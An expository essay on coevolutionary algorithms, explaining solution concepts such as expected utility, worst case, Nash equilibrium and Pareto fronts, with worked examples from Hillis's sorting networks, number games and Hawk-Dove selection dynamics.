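# Solution concepts in coevolutionary algorithms and what coevolution optimizes

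## Evolving agents without a fixed measure of quality

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure modelled loosely on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, discards the weaker ones, and replaces them with altered and recombined copies of the rest. A coevolutionary algorithm is a variant in which a candidate's score comes from its encounters with other candidates that are evolving at the same time. For example, a chess program might be scored on its games against other evolving chess programs.

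Researchers use coevolutionary algorithms mostly when they cannot define a measure of quality in advance. *Coevolutionary Principles* (Popovici, Bucci and colleagues, 2012), a survey chapter, describes the field's problems as ones with no known function for evaluating candidates. It notes that without such a function, it is hard to judge whether an algorithm is making progress.

### The ordinary evolutionary algorithm

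The programmer first chooses a way to write a candidate down as a string of bits or numbers, its genome, and then runs a loop:

1. Create a starting population of genomes, usually at random.
2. Decode each genome into a candidate and score it with the fitness function, a rule that takes a candidate and returns a number.
3. Select: let candidates with higher scores survive or reproduce more often.
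4. Vary: make new genomes from the survivors by crossover (splicing part of one genome onto part of another) and mutation (small random changes).
5. Go back to step 2 with the new population.

The procedure tends to find good candidates, though not necessarily the best one. Ordinarily the fitness function stays the same, so a candidate that scores 0.8 in generation 5 would also score 0.8 in generation 5,000. If a plot of the best score over time goes up, the population has improved by the programmer's measure.

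### Hillis's sorting networks

The standard early example of coevolution is Daniel Hillis's work on evolving sorting networks, described in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990). A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-exchange steps, each of which swaps the numbers at two given positions in a sequence if they are in the wrong order. A good network sorts every possible input in few steps.

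Hillis wrote that networks for 16 inputs had "a long history of successive surprises". Bose and Nelson used 65 exchanges in their 1962 network and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others got down to 63 in 1964, Shapiro to 62 in 1969, and Green to 60 later that year, still the record when Hillis wrote. Checking a network is much easier than finding one. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence, so 2^16 = 65,536 tests are enough to check whether a 16-input network is correct.

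Hillis began with ordinary evolution. He placed 65,536 networks on a two-dimensional grid and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. Each genome encoded between 60 and 120 exchanges. A network's fitness was the percentage of input cases it sorted correctly, which the program could estimate from a random sample of cases. The better half of the population reproduced, mating with near neighbours on the grid. The best network had 65 exchanges, no better than the 1962 design.

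He saw two problems. The population would settle on a reasonable network and its variants, a local optimum from which it could hardly improve without first getting worse. Also, after the first few generations almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish the better networks.

To fix this, he added a second population made of tests, the "parasites". Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 input sequences and had a location on the same grid as the networks. The program scored each network on the sequences at its location, and scored the parasite there on how many of those sequences the network failed to sort. Parasites went through the same selection, crossover and mutation as the networks. If a flawed design spread through the grid, parasites that exposed the flaw scored well and multiplied, and the design lost its advantage.

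Hillis reports that runs with a fixed criterion tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no such tendency even after tens of thousands. Each generation also took less computation with parasites, because a network faced only a few tests at a time. The best network had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

This evidence is only suggestive. Hillis says that the runs with parasites did "consistently" better, but the paper gives only the best network from each procedure and not the number of runs, and he calls the results preliminary. He also gave the search a good deal of help. Most of the best known networks open with the same 32 exchanges, so he built those into the starting population and randomised only the rest.

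Hillis's problem was easier than most of those that came later because he could measure any network's quality by running it on all 65,536 sequences. Coevolution helped him pursue a goal he had already fixed, with less computation and less risk of getting stuck. In computer security, where the two populations might be attacks and defences, nobody has a complete list of future attacks. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) recommends competitive coevolution for domains like this, which have no outside measure of performance and where a candidate does well or badly only relative to others.

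### Opponents and parts

In some coevolutionary systems, candidates work together rather than compete. The *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining* separates two kinds of system. Its entry *Test-Based Coevolution* (2017) covers systems that develop solutions together with challenging tests for them, as Hillis's did. *Compositional Coevolution* (2017) covers systems in which each individual is a component that can be evaluated only in combination with others. If one population holds aircraft wings and another holds engines, a wing has no score until the program attaches it to an engine, and a good wing attached to a poor engine will score badly. Potter and De Jong built this kind of system in *Cooperative Coevolution*, where the subcomponents of a solution evolve as separate cooperating species.

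People often call test-based systems competitive and compositional ones cooperative, but according to the encyclopedia, the terms overlap without matching exactly. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization* (Popovici, 2017) gives an example that shows why. An engineer wants to place a limited number of automatic valves in a network of water pipes so that, when pipes break, the valves can isolate the damage and most sites still get water. The candidates are valve placements and the tests are damage scenarios. These scenarios challenge the placements as an opponent would, although a burst pipe is not an opponent in the ordinary sense. The solution concepts below mostly concern test-based problems.

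### Learners, tests and payoffs

The two sides have many names in the literature, such as hosts and parasites, solutions and tests, or designs and test cases. This section calls them learners and tests. A learner is a candidate whose performance the search is meant to improve. A test is an opponent or problem case used to evaluate learners, and it may itself evolve. The payoff G(L,T) is the outcome that learner L obtains against test T. For sorting networks, G(L,T) is 1 if network L sorts sequence T and 0 otherwise. For chess, it could be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

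A coevolutionary algorithm can treat G as a black box, running each encounter and recording the result without needing a formula. This is part of the method's appeal. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) points out that gradient-based training requires a differentiable payoff, and that many real problems, including those with discrete strategies, lack one. The time needed to run an encounter can vary widely. In Popovici's piping problem, it ranges from milliseconds to hours, depending on the simulation.

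The payoff matrix is a grid of all the payoffs, with a row for each learner and a column for each test. Here is a small invented example, with two averages added on the right.

| Learner | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | Average, all six tests | Average, T4 to T6 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| L2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
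| L3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Real payoff matrices are far too large to fill in. The matrix for 16-input sorting networks has 65,536 columns, even when inputs are limited to zeros and ones, and vastly more rows. Popovici stresses that one evaluation in ordinary optimization returns a candidate's quality, while in a test-based problem it returns a single cell of the matrix. Even a rough estimate of a learner's quality usually takes several evaluations.

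A coevolutionary algorithm therefore evaluates learners only on the tests currently in the population. Suppose that in the table above the test population holds only T4, T5 and T6. L2 then looks like the best learner, and selection will favour it over L1, even though L1 has the higher average over all six tests. A learner's subjective fitness is its score against current opponents, and its objective fitness is its score on a fixed external standard, here the average over all six tests. Selection acts on subjective fitness, which *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes as an estimate from a sample, with the complication that the population supplying the sample is itself evolving.

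Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, measured how far the two kinds of fitness can diverge on a small problem. The learners were rules for a ring of nine on-off cells, which update each cell using only its near neighbours. The aim was a rule that turns all the cells on if most of them started on, and all of them off otherwise. Nine cells have only 512 starting patterns, so they could check every rule against every test. They ran an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that scored each rule on all 512 patterns, and coevolutionary versions in which 100 rules faced an evolving population of 64 patterns. They ran each set-up ten times.

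Coevolution performed better when Yo and de Jong compared the algorithms at equal numbers of encounters, especially early on. It used one-eighth as many encounters per generation, which more than made up for its less complete scoring. But in individual runs, the correlation between subjective and objective fitness was sometimes negative, meaning that the rules with higher scores in those generations tended to be worse when scored on all the tests. The algorithm cannot detect this itself. Yo and de Jong could detect it only because they had all 512 tests and had decided beforehand to measure quality by the average over them.

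### Some game theory

The payoff matrix is also the basic object of game theory. In game theory, a strategy is a plan for playing a game that covers every situation that could come up. An evolved chess program is a strategy in this sense, and so, loosely, is a sorting network or a set of test sequences.

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other side's equal loss. Hillis's set-up was effectively zero-sum, since the parasite gained a point and the network lost one for every sequence the network failed to sort. (The two scores add up to the number of sequences rather than to zero, but subtracting a constant doesn't change which outcomes each side prefers.) In compositional problems, all the parts of a whole usually share one score, so they gain and lose together. Test-based problems need not be zero-sum either. The scoring rule that worked best for Yo and de Jong gave a test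 part of its credit for distinguishing between learners, so a test that every learner failed did not earn that part.

Dominance is the least controversial way to compare two learners. One learner dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. In the table, L1 dominates L3 because it matches L3 on four tests and beats it on T3 and T4. There seems to be no reason to prefer L3. Neither L1 nor L2 dominates the other, because each passes tests that the other fails. Such pairs are common when there are many tests, and dominance does not rank them.

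A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over candidates, one of which the player draws afresh for each play. If one side draws candidate i with probability p_i and the other draws candidate j with probability q_j, the expected payoff to the first side is

G(p,q) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j G(i,j),

the average of the matrix entries weighted by how often each pairing comes up. Rock-paper-scissors shows why anyone would want to mix. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Any single choice loses every time to one particular reply, whereas drawing each of the three with probability 1/3 gives an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does.

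Rock-paper-scissors is also the simplest intransitive game. A relation is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Being taller is transitive, and being a faster runner mostly is. But scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, while scissors lose to rock, so the three can't be ranked from worst to best.

If a population evolving in this game starts as all rock, a mutant that plays paper wins all its games against the residents and takes over. Scissors then displaces paper in the same way, and rock displaces scissors. Each new type had excellent subjective fitness when it arrived because it beat the type before it, yet after three replacements the population is back where it began. Researchers call this cycling, and it is one of several ways a coevolutionary run can keep changing without making progress.

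The doubt raised by rock, paper and scissors also applies to evolved chess players. Players from generation 5,000 might beat those from generation 4,999 but lose to those from generation 1. Even if they beat generation 1 as well, a different set of opponents might rank generation 1 higher. Hillis could settle such a dispute between two sorting networks by running both on all 65,536 sequences. Where nobody has supplied a fitness function, it is unclear by what standard the last generation is better than the first.

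## Why payoffs alone do not say what coevolution optimizes

Researchers in coevolution call the missing standard of success a solution concept, a term they took from game theory. A solution concept is a rule that determines, from all the payoffs, which candidates, mixtures or sets of candidates count as solutions. Sevan Ficici made the case for the idea in his 2004 dissertation, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms*. In *Academic Activities*, Bucci credits him with proposing it and says it helped clarify what coevolutionary algorithms do. Yo and de Jong hold that designers of a coevolutionary system should start from the solution concept they want.

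Ficici argues that the payoff matrix doesn't determine which learner the search should look for, even when a programmer has run every learner on every test and knows every cell.

### Defining a solution concept

Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, define a problem as a list of five things:

(X, Y, f₁, f₂, S₁ × S₂).

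X and Y are the two players' strategy sets. The payoff functions f₁ and f₂ each take one strategy from X and one from Y and return a number. The solutions are the pairs with one member from S₁, a subset of X, and one from S₂, a subset of Y. Because the solution set is part of the problem's definition, changing it gives a different problem, even if the strategies and payoffs stay the same.

The definition puts no conditions on the solution set, which could even consist of the worst strategies available to both players. Benford and Lehre acknowledge that the set need not be meaningful or practical. They mostly study one sensible choice, strict Nash equilibria, and ask how reliably an algorithm keeps such an equilibrium after finding it. But the generality is useful to them because some of their negative results apply whenever there is a single solution pair, however that pair was chosen.

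*Heurystyczne algorytmy odkrywania funkcji oceny w problemach opartych na testach* (Liskowski, 2018), a Polish dissertation on test-based problems, similarly defines a problem as a set of candidates, a set of tests, a function that returns the outcome of each encounter, and a solution concept. Liskowski points out that if there is only one test, the problem reduces to ordinary optimization with the outcome on that test as the fitness function, so a solution concept is needed only when there are two or more tests.

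A solution need not be a single candidate. In *Co-optimization*, Service (2008) says that a solution concept specifies what form a solution takes and which things of that form are solutions. A solution might be one learner, a probability distribution over strategies, or, in a compositional problem, a wing together with an engine. Benford and Lehre's solution set contains pairs of individual strategies, so it can include mixed strategies only if X and Y contain probability distributions.

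Service writes out the main concepts as formulas. In the notation of learners and tests, with the Nash condition simplified to the zero-sum case, they are:

- Maximum expected utility: L is a solution if E[G(L,T)] ≥ E[G(L′,T)] for every learner L′, where E is the average over tests T drawn from a stated distribution.
- Best worst case: L is a solution if min G(L,T) ≥ min G(L′,T) for every learner L′, where each minimum is over all tests T.
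- Nash equilibrium: a pair of mixed strategies (p,q) is a solution if G(p′,q) ≤ G(p,q) ≤ G(p,q′) for every p′ and q′. Learners cannot raise the payoff by switching away from p, and tests cannot lower it by switching away from q.
- Pareto front: L is a solution if no learner dominates it.

Expected utility and best worst case give every learner a number, so either could serve as a fitness function. Nash equilibrium and the Pareto front do not, because an equilibrium is a pair of mixtures and the front is usually a set of several learners with no order among them.

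The claim that coevolution has no fitness function therefore needs some qualification. In Popovici's valve-placement problem, a placement's average performance over all possible damage is a valid fitness function, though it takes too much computation to calculate exactly. But nothing in the payoffs shows that this function is the right one.

### From pairs to a goal

Ficici's argument has four premises:

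1. A payoff belongs to a pair, made up of one learner and one test.
2. To rank individual learners, one needs a rule for combining each learner's payoffs across tests.
3. More than one such rule is reasonable.
4. Reasonable rules can disagree about the same payoffs.

It follows that the payoffs do not determine which learners are solutions. Someone has to add a rule.

In a test-based problem, payoffs belong by definition to pairs. Popovici writes M(s,t) for how well valve placement s copes with damage t, and g(s) for the overall quality of the placement. The goal is to maximize g, but g is undefined until someone decides how to build it from M. She mentions using the average, total or lowest value of M over all damage scenarios, or treating each scenario as a separate objective instead of using a single number. The average and the total always rank placements the same way, because the total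 is the average multiplied by the number of scenarios, but the lowest value can rank them differently.

Dominance ranks learners without a combining rule, but it leaves too many pairs unranked. Liskowski notes that two unrelated candidates are much more likely to be incomparable than ranked, and increasingly so as the number of tests grows. Suppose that each of two learners is equally likely to do better on any given test, independently of the other tests, and that there are no ties. The chance that one dominates the other on n tests is then 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 4 for three tests and 1 in 512 for ten. Real payoffs are rarely independent, so these figures are only a guide, but an algorithm that has to choose parents from a large population usually needs more than dominance. Popovici and colleagues describe coevolutionary algorithms as relying on aggregated outcomes for selection.

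Most of these rules have a reasonable use in the valve problem. An engineer who expects accidental bursts and knows roughly how often each kind happens might want the best average. Someone protecting the network from saboteurs might care more about the worst case. An engineer who hasn't decided how much each usage site matters might ask for the Pareto front and choose from it later.

Yo and de Jong tried another rule, guiding selection with a weighted score in which a learner earns more for passing a test that few learners pass. In the six-test table above, L1 passes four tests and L2 passes three, so L1 has the higher average. Suppose each test is instead weighted by one over the number of learners that pass it. L1 passes three tests that one other learner also passes and one that only L1 passes, so it scores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5. L2 passes one test that one other learner also passes and two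 that only L2 passes, so it ties with L1 at ½ + 2 = 2.5. If L3 then leaves the population, L1 moves ahead by 3.5 to 2.5, although neither learner's results have changed.

The same difficulty comes up when a run ends and the programmer has to choose what to output. Benford and Lehre observe that, without a fitness function that applies to a single strategy, identifying the best strategy so far is "both expensive and subjective". The choice would still be subjective even with enough computing power to handle the expense.

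### Four learners and three tests

A small invented matrix is enough to prove that solution concepts can pick different solutions from the same payoffs. Learners are selected for high payoffs, and tests for keeping those payoffs low.

| Learner | t1 | t2 | t3 | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 3 |

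When all tests are equally likely, a candidate's expected utility is the sum of its row divided by three. A gets (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6, B gets 12/3 = 4, C gets (0 + 3 + 9)/3 = 4, and D gets 10/3, or about 3.33, so A is the solution under maximum expected utility.

For best worst case, take the lowest entry in each row. These are 0, 4, 0 and 3, so B is the solution.

The Pareto front is the set of learners that no other learner dominates. B dominates D, because it scores 4 against D's 3 on t1 and t2 and ties with it on t3. No learner dominates A, B or C. A scores higher than B and C on t1 and t2 but lower on t3, and B compares with C in the same way. The front is therefore {A, B, C}.

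The Nash equilibrium takes more work. Suppose the learner side plays A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is

- 9p against t1,
- 9p + 3(1 − p) against t2,
- 9(1 − p) against t3.

The payoff against t2 is never lower than against t1, so the test side gains nothing by using t2 instead of t1. The learner side can therefore guarantee the smaller of 9p and 9(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½, where both are 4.5.

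If the tests play t1 and t3 with probability ½ each, the expected payoff is 4.5 for A and C, 4 for B, and 3.5 for D. No learner, and so no mixture of learners, can get more than 4.5 against this mixture of tests. Playing A and C with probability ½ each against it is an equilibrium with value 4.5.

This equilibrium is unique. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy for the learners guarantees at least the value of the game, which is 4.5 here. Any mixture that includes B or D earns less than 4.5 against an even split of t1 and t3, so it can't be an equilibrium strategy. Among mixtures of A and C, only the even split guarantees 4.5. On the test side, the learners' equilibrium mixture earns 6 against t2, so no equilibrium strategy for the tests can include t2. Against any uneven split of t1 and t3, either A or C would earn more than 4.5.

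The four concepts therefore give different solutions for the same twelve numbers: A, B, an even mixture of A and C, and the set {A, B, C}. Only D is in none of these solutions.

An even mixture of A and C has expected payoffs of 4.5, 6 and 4.5 on the three tests, all higher than B's 4. B therefore can't have the highest average under any weighting of the tests, because the mean of A's and C's averages is always above 4 and so at least one of them beats B. Yet a user who has to commit to one learner and wants the highest guaranteed score should choose B. The mixture guarantees 4.5 only in expectation, and on any particular play it might draw A, meet t3 and score 0.

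The answers also depend on whether the sizes of the payoffs matter or only their order. If every 9 in the matrix becomes a 5, the order of the outcomes stays the same, since 5 is still the best result, followed by 4, 3 and 0. But A's average falls to 3.33 and C's to 2.67, so B now has the highest average. The equilibrium also moves to B, because B guarantees 4 and the other learners get at most 3.5 against an even mixture of t1 and t3. B still has the best worst case, and the front is still {A, B, C}.

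Liskowski's definition requires only that outcomes be ordered from worst to best. This order is enough for dominance and for the worst case, but averages and mixtures also depend on how much better one outcome is than another. For example, scoring a chess win as 3 and a draw as 1, rather than 1 and ½, can change which player has the best average, even though every game has the same result.

In rock-paper-scissors, the solution concepts differ mostly in the form of the solution. Each strategy averages 0 against the three opponents and has a worst result of −1, and none dominates another. The slide *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* proposes a generalisation of the Pareto front as the solution to a coevolutionary problem, and for this game that solution is the set of all three strategies. The Nash equilibrium is the mixed strategy that plays each with probability 1/3.

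Whether the population that cycles from rock to paper to scissors is failing depends on the chosen goal, which the payoffs don't determine. If the goal is the highest average payoff over the three opponents, or the best worst-case payoff, the population is at a solution at every stage, because all three strategies tie. If the goal is the Nash equilibrium, a population in which every member plays the same strategy is never at a solution.

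### Some objections

In some problems the choice makes much less difference. Service describes a concept he calls maximization over all test cases, under which a learner is a solution only if it gets the highest available payoff on every single test. If such a learner exists, it is a solution under the other concepts too:

- Its average is the highest under any distribution, because it is at least as good as every rival on each test.
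- Its worst result is the highest, because on whichever test that worst result occurs, every rival does no better.
- No learner dominates it, because no learner beats it anywhere.
- Paired with a test that holds it to its lowest payoff, it forms a Nash equilibrium. The learner side can't improve against that test, and the test side can't do more damage to that learner.

Hillis wanted a sorting network that sorts every sequence. Such a network gets the top score on every test, so nobody needs to choose between judging networks by their average score and judging them by their worst. Popovici calls this kind of task a search problem rather than an optimization problem, since the goal is to find a network with a particular property. A perfect network is also the answer if the task is restated as maximizing the number of sequences sorted.

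Even when one learner is best on every test, the solution concepts can disagree, because they all include that learner but some include others as well. Suppose two learners have payoffs (5, 9) and (5, 6) on two tests. The first is best on both tests and dominates the second. But their worst results are equal, so both are solutions under best worst case. Both can also appear in a Nash equilibrium, since the test player will choose the first test, where either learner gets 5.

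The agreement also depends on such a learner existing. Suppose Hillis had limited his networks to so few exchanges that none could sort every sequence. Every network would then fail at least one test, so its worst score would be 0, and under best worst case all of them would be solutions. A network that failed one sequence would count as no better than one that failed half of them, though the average would still separate the two. In the four-learner matrix, A is best on t1 and t2 but C is best on t3, so maximization over all test cases has no solution. Service says that many real problems have none, because doing well on some tests means doing worse on others.

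Agreement between the concepts can be misleading if tests are missing. Without t3, A is best on every test in the matrix. It has the highest average and worst score, it is the only learner on the front, and the equilibrium is to play it with certainty. A programmer whose test population had lost t3 would see no conflict between the concepts and might conclude that the choice of concept didn't matter.

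Using maximum expected utility as the default solution concept still requires a choice of which tests to average over. Service describes this concept, sometimes with unequal weights on the tests, as one of the most commonly used in the field. Suppose a programmer replaces t3 with three slightly different tests that all give the same payoffs as t3. With five equally likely tests, A averages 18/5 = 3.6 and C averages 30/5 = 6, so C overtakes A, even though the learners are the same and the new tests pose no new kind of challenge. A uniform average therefore depends on how the list of tests was made. Sometimes there are good grounds for a particular distribution, such as records of how often each type of pipe breaks, but the payoff matrix doesn't contain that information.

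The right solution concept depends partly on whether the learner can randomise and whether an opponent picks the tests to beat it. Both depend on how people will use the result, so they can differ between two problems with the same payoff matrix. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium gives the best guarantee available to a player who can randomise, which is a good reason to use it in poker. That reason is weaker for a water network, where the engineer can build only one set of valves and can't draw a new placement at random each time a pipe bursts. If the learners in the matrix were valve placements, the engineer couldn't install the even mixture of A and C. Also, no opponent is choosing where pipes burst in order to do the most harm.

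These objections narrow the argument. The choice of solution concept may be easy when one learner is best on every test, or when someone has independent grounds for a particular rule. But when tests conflict, the payoffs alone don't determine which solution concept to use.

### By design or by accident

Ficici also says that every coevolutionary algorithm implements some solution concept, "by design or by accident". A programmer who scores learners on their average against the current tests may never have thought about the goal of the search, but that scoring rule still favours A over B when all three tests are present in equal numbers. The entry *Solution Concept* (2010) in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning treats the concept an algorithm implements as the set of individuals to which it can converge, and advises designers to check whether that concept is the one they intended.

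The argument's premises concern payoffs alone, so it doesn't show that coevolution optimizes nothing definite. A running algorithm also has a rule for choosing parents, a way of choosing tests, and a rule for what to output at the end. Together these can determine what it optimizes, even if nobody thought much about them, just as a counting method determines the winner from a set of ranked ballots.

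Researchers have treated the solution concepts that algorithms implement as definite enough to analyse. In a 2005 paper, Ficici shows that the concept implemented by the conventional coevolutionary algorithm does not guarantee that its successive answers keep improving. This would be hard to prove about an algorithm with no definite goal. Service and Tauritz, in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, likewise compare algorithms according to the solution concepts they implement.

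The four premises show that a solution concept must come from somewhere other than the payoffs, but they don't show that every algorithm has one, as Ficici claims. The encyclopedia's definition is also hard to apply to algorithms that never converge.

In a simple procedure on the four-learner matrix, at each step the whole of each population switches to the best reply to the other's last choice. If the learners start with A and the tests with t1, the tests switch to t3, which holds A to 0. The learners then switch to C, which scores 9 on t3. The tests go back to t1, which holds C to 0, and the learners go back to A. The populations repeat these four steps and never converge.

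Over a long run, the learners split their time evenly between A and C, the tests split theirs evenly between t1 and t3, and the average payoff is 4.5. These are exactly the equilibrium proportions and value. Someone who saw only this matrix might conclude that the procedure accidentally implements Nash equilibrium in its long-run averages.

The match between the procedure and the equilibrium disappears if A's payoffs on t1 and t2 rise from 9 to 18. The best replies stay the same, so the procedure still spends half its time at A. But the equilibrium now plays A only one-third of the time and C two-thirds, since 18 × ⅓ = 9 × ⅔ = 6. The match in the original matrix came from the symmetry of the 9s and 0s. A solution concept is a rule that applies to any payoffs, so finding out which one an algorithm implements requires checking how its results change when the payoffs do.

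Benford and Lehre's definition allows any solution set, so the procedure could still be said to implement the concept "whatever mixture the best-reply cycle produces". But if a concept can be anything, the claim that every algorithm implements one is true and tells us almost nothing. To be informative, a concept needs a description that doesn't amount to running the algorithm and that holds across many payoff matrices.

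Choosing a solution concept on purpose doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will implement it. A programmer can intend the Nash equilibrium but write a selection rule that leads to A. Samothrakis and Lucas (2011) write that intransitivity makes it questionable what the end product of a coevolutionary run can achieve. They say solution concepts removed part of the problem, but representing and reaching game-theoretic solutions efficiently is still not trivial.

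## What coevolution finds when no solution concept is chosen

A programmer who hasn't chosen a solution concept will probably just score candidates against their current opponents and hope that quality goes up. Wiegand (2003) writes in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* that coevolutionary algorithms frustrate practitioners more often than not and often do badly even on fairly simple problems.

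*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes four common failures. A population may cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. It may specialise in a way nobody wanted, which leaves it fragile when conditions change. It may settle at a mediocre equilibrium. Or two populations may disengage, meaning that one gets so far ahead that scores no longer separate the better individuals from the worse. Researchers also describe forgetting, in which a population loses an ability that its current opponents don't test.

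### Numbers games

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) invented three "number games" so simple that they could see a candidate's true quality and compare it with how well the candidate appeared to do against its opponents.

In the simplest game, a candidate is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. Noble's lecture on what can go wrong in coevolution, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describes a run of this game with two populations of 25. Each individual played 15 members of the other population, and both populations climbed to the maximum.

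When each individual played only one opponent, the populations periodically disengaged, partly because a single game gives little information. Suppose we compare a 45 with a 55, and the possible opponents are 40, 50 and 60. Against all three, the 45 wins once and the 55 wins twice, so the better candidate scores higher. If each plays just one opponent drawn at random, the 55 scores higher with probability 4/9, the 45 with probability 1/9, and they tie with probability 4/9. Once every member of one population is above every member of the other, all comparisons within a population are ties. Selection then picks parents at random, and mutations can lower the numbers without penalty until the two ranges overlap again.

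Cartlidge's remedy for disengagement is "reduced virulence". Unlike Hillis's scheme, it gives a parasite that defeats every host lower fitness than one that loses to some. The name comes from biology, where a parasite that kills all its hosts has nothing left to live on. Cartlidge reports that the technique reduced disengagement in both simple and complex problems and outperformed the only known alternatives.

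A second game produces specialists. Each candidate now has ten numbers, and a good candidate is high on all ten. The winner of a contest is the player with the higher number on the dimension where the two differ most. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 10, and a generalist with 6 on every dimension meets a specialist with 10 on the first and 3 on the other nine. They differ by 4 on the first dimension and by 3 on the rest, so the specialist wins, even though its numbers total 37 and the generalist's total 60. Noble reports that populations in this game specialised on a few dimensions at a time and never produced true generalists.

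The same example shows how forgetting can happen. While the first dimension decides every contest, a candidate can get worse on the other nine and still win as often. In chess, a population that has learned to answer an opening may forget how once opponents stop playing it, since a mutant that can't answer it scores just as well. If the opening comes back, the population has to learn the answer again. The obvious remedy is to keep old opponents in memory.

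In a third version, the program compares two players on the dimension where they are most similar, which makes the game intransitive. Suppose there are two dimensions and everyone in the population is (5, 5). A (6, 3) mutant differs from the residents by 1 on the first dimension and 2 on the second, so the first decides, and the mutant wins all its games against them. Once (6, 3) has taken over, a (4, 4) mutant differs from the residents by 2 on the first dimension and 1 on the second, so it wins on the second and takes over. Both newcomers beat all the residents they replaced, but the population is now worse on both dimensions than when it started. A (5, 5) mutant would now beat everyone, so the population could also return to its starting point and repeat the cycle.

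Noble says that selection in this game can lower objective fitness, and that the decline isn't random drift. When this happens, subjective and objective fitness are opposed. Watson and Pollack found that the gap between perceived and external performance, and strategies with several dimensions, can cause oscillation and failure even without intransitivity.

### Hawks, doves and the selection rule

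Failures can also appear or disappear when the programmer keeps the game the same and changes how the algorithm turns scores into offspring. Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, compared selection methods on simple symmetric games whose Nash equilibrium is a stable mixture of types. Hawk–Dove is the textbook game of this kind. Hawks fight over food and doves share it. Here is a version with invented payoffs to the player in the row:

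| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | 0 | 3 |
| Dove | 1 | 2 |

The game is variable-sum, since two hawks get a total of 0 and two doves get a total of 4. Let h be the share of hawks in a large population where everyone plays everyone. A hawk averages 3(1 − h), and a dove averages h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − h, so the hawk's advantage is 1 − 2h. This is zero when h is one half, where neither type gains by switching, so an even mixture is the equilibrium. Hawks do better than doves when h is below one half and worse when it is above, so one might expect any sensible selection rule to steer the population towards one half.

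The table below shows how several selection rules change a population that starts with 20% hawks, assuming the population is very large and there is no mutation. Fitness-proportional selection gives each candidate offspring in proportion to its score. Truncation here keeps the better half of the population. In a tournament of two, the program draws two candidates and copies the one with the higher score. Boltzmann selection gives a candidate with score w offspring in proportion to e^(βw), where a larger β means stronger selection.

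| Share of hawks, % | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-proportional | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 39 | 42 | 44 |
| Truncation, best half | 20 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Tournament of two | 20 | 36 | 59 | 35 | 58 | 33 | 55 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 20 | 31 | 40 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| Boltzmann, β = 6 | 20 | 90 | 7 | 93 | 7 | 93 | 7 |

Proportional selection and weak Boltzmann selection approach the equilibrium. The other three rules overshoot it again and again.

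Suppose 49% of the population are hawks, just short of the equilibrium. Hawks outscore doves by only 0.02, so proportional selection makes a small correction, to about 49.3%. Truncation uses only the order of the scores. Every hawk ranks above every dove, so all the hawks survive, doves fill the few remaining places, and the next generation is 98% hawks. Tournaments also use only the order, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a huge one. When several types coexist at an equilibrium, their scores are equal, and a rule that ignores the size of differences can't make smaller corrections as the population gets close.

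Boltzmann selection responds to the size of fitness differences, but it can respond too strongly. Near the equilibrium of this game, each generation multiplies the population's distance from 50% hawks by 1 − β/2. With β = 1, the distance halves each generation. With β above 4, the multiplier is below −1, so the population overshoots by more than its original error. At β = 6, it ends up alternating between about 7% and 93% hawks.

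The regular cycle in the truncation row is fragile because it is extremely sensitive to the starting point, which is the mark of chaos. Truncation doubles the share of hawks when they are in the minority and the share of doves when hawks are in the majority. Any difference between two runs therefore also doubles each generation, as long as both runs are on the same side of one half. A run that starts with 20.1% hawks instead of 20% has 46% hawks after eight generations, when the original run has 20%.

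Truncation can also stop at a point that makes no sense in game theory. If a hawk's payoff against a dove rises from 3 to 4, the equilibrium moves to two-thirds hawks. Truncation takes a population with 30% hawks to 60%. Hawks still score higher there, so the best half of the population consists entirely of hawks, and the doves disappear. Without mutation they never return, even though a single dove would score 1 in a population where everyone else scores 0.

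Besides proportional selection, Ficici and colleagues tested truncation, linear ranking, tournaments, Boltzmann selection and two methods from evolution strategies, which differ in whether parents compete with their own offspring for survival. Of these, only Boltzmann selection reached the mixed equilibrium, and only when selection pressure was low enough. The others failed unconditionally, and their populations went instead to fixed points with no game-theoretic justification, to cycles or to chaos.

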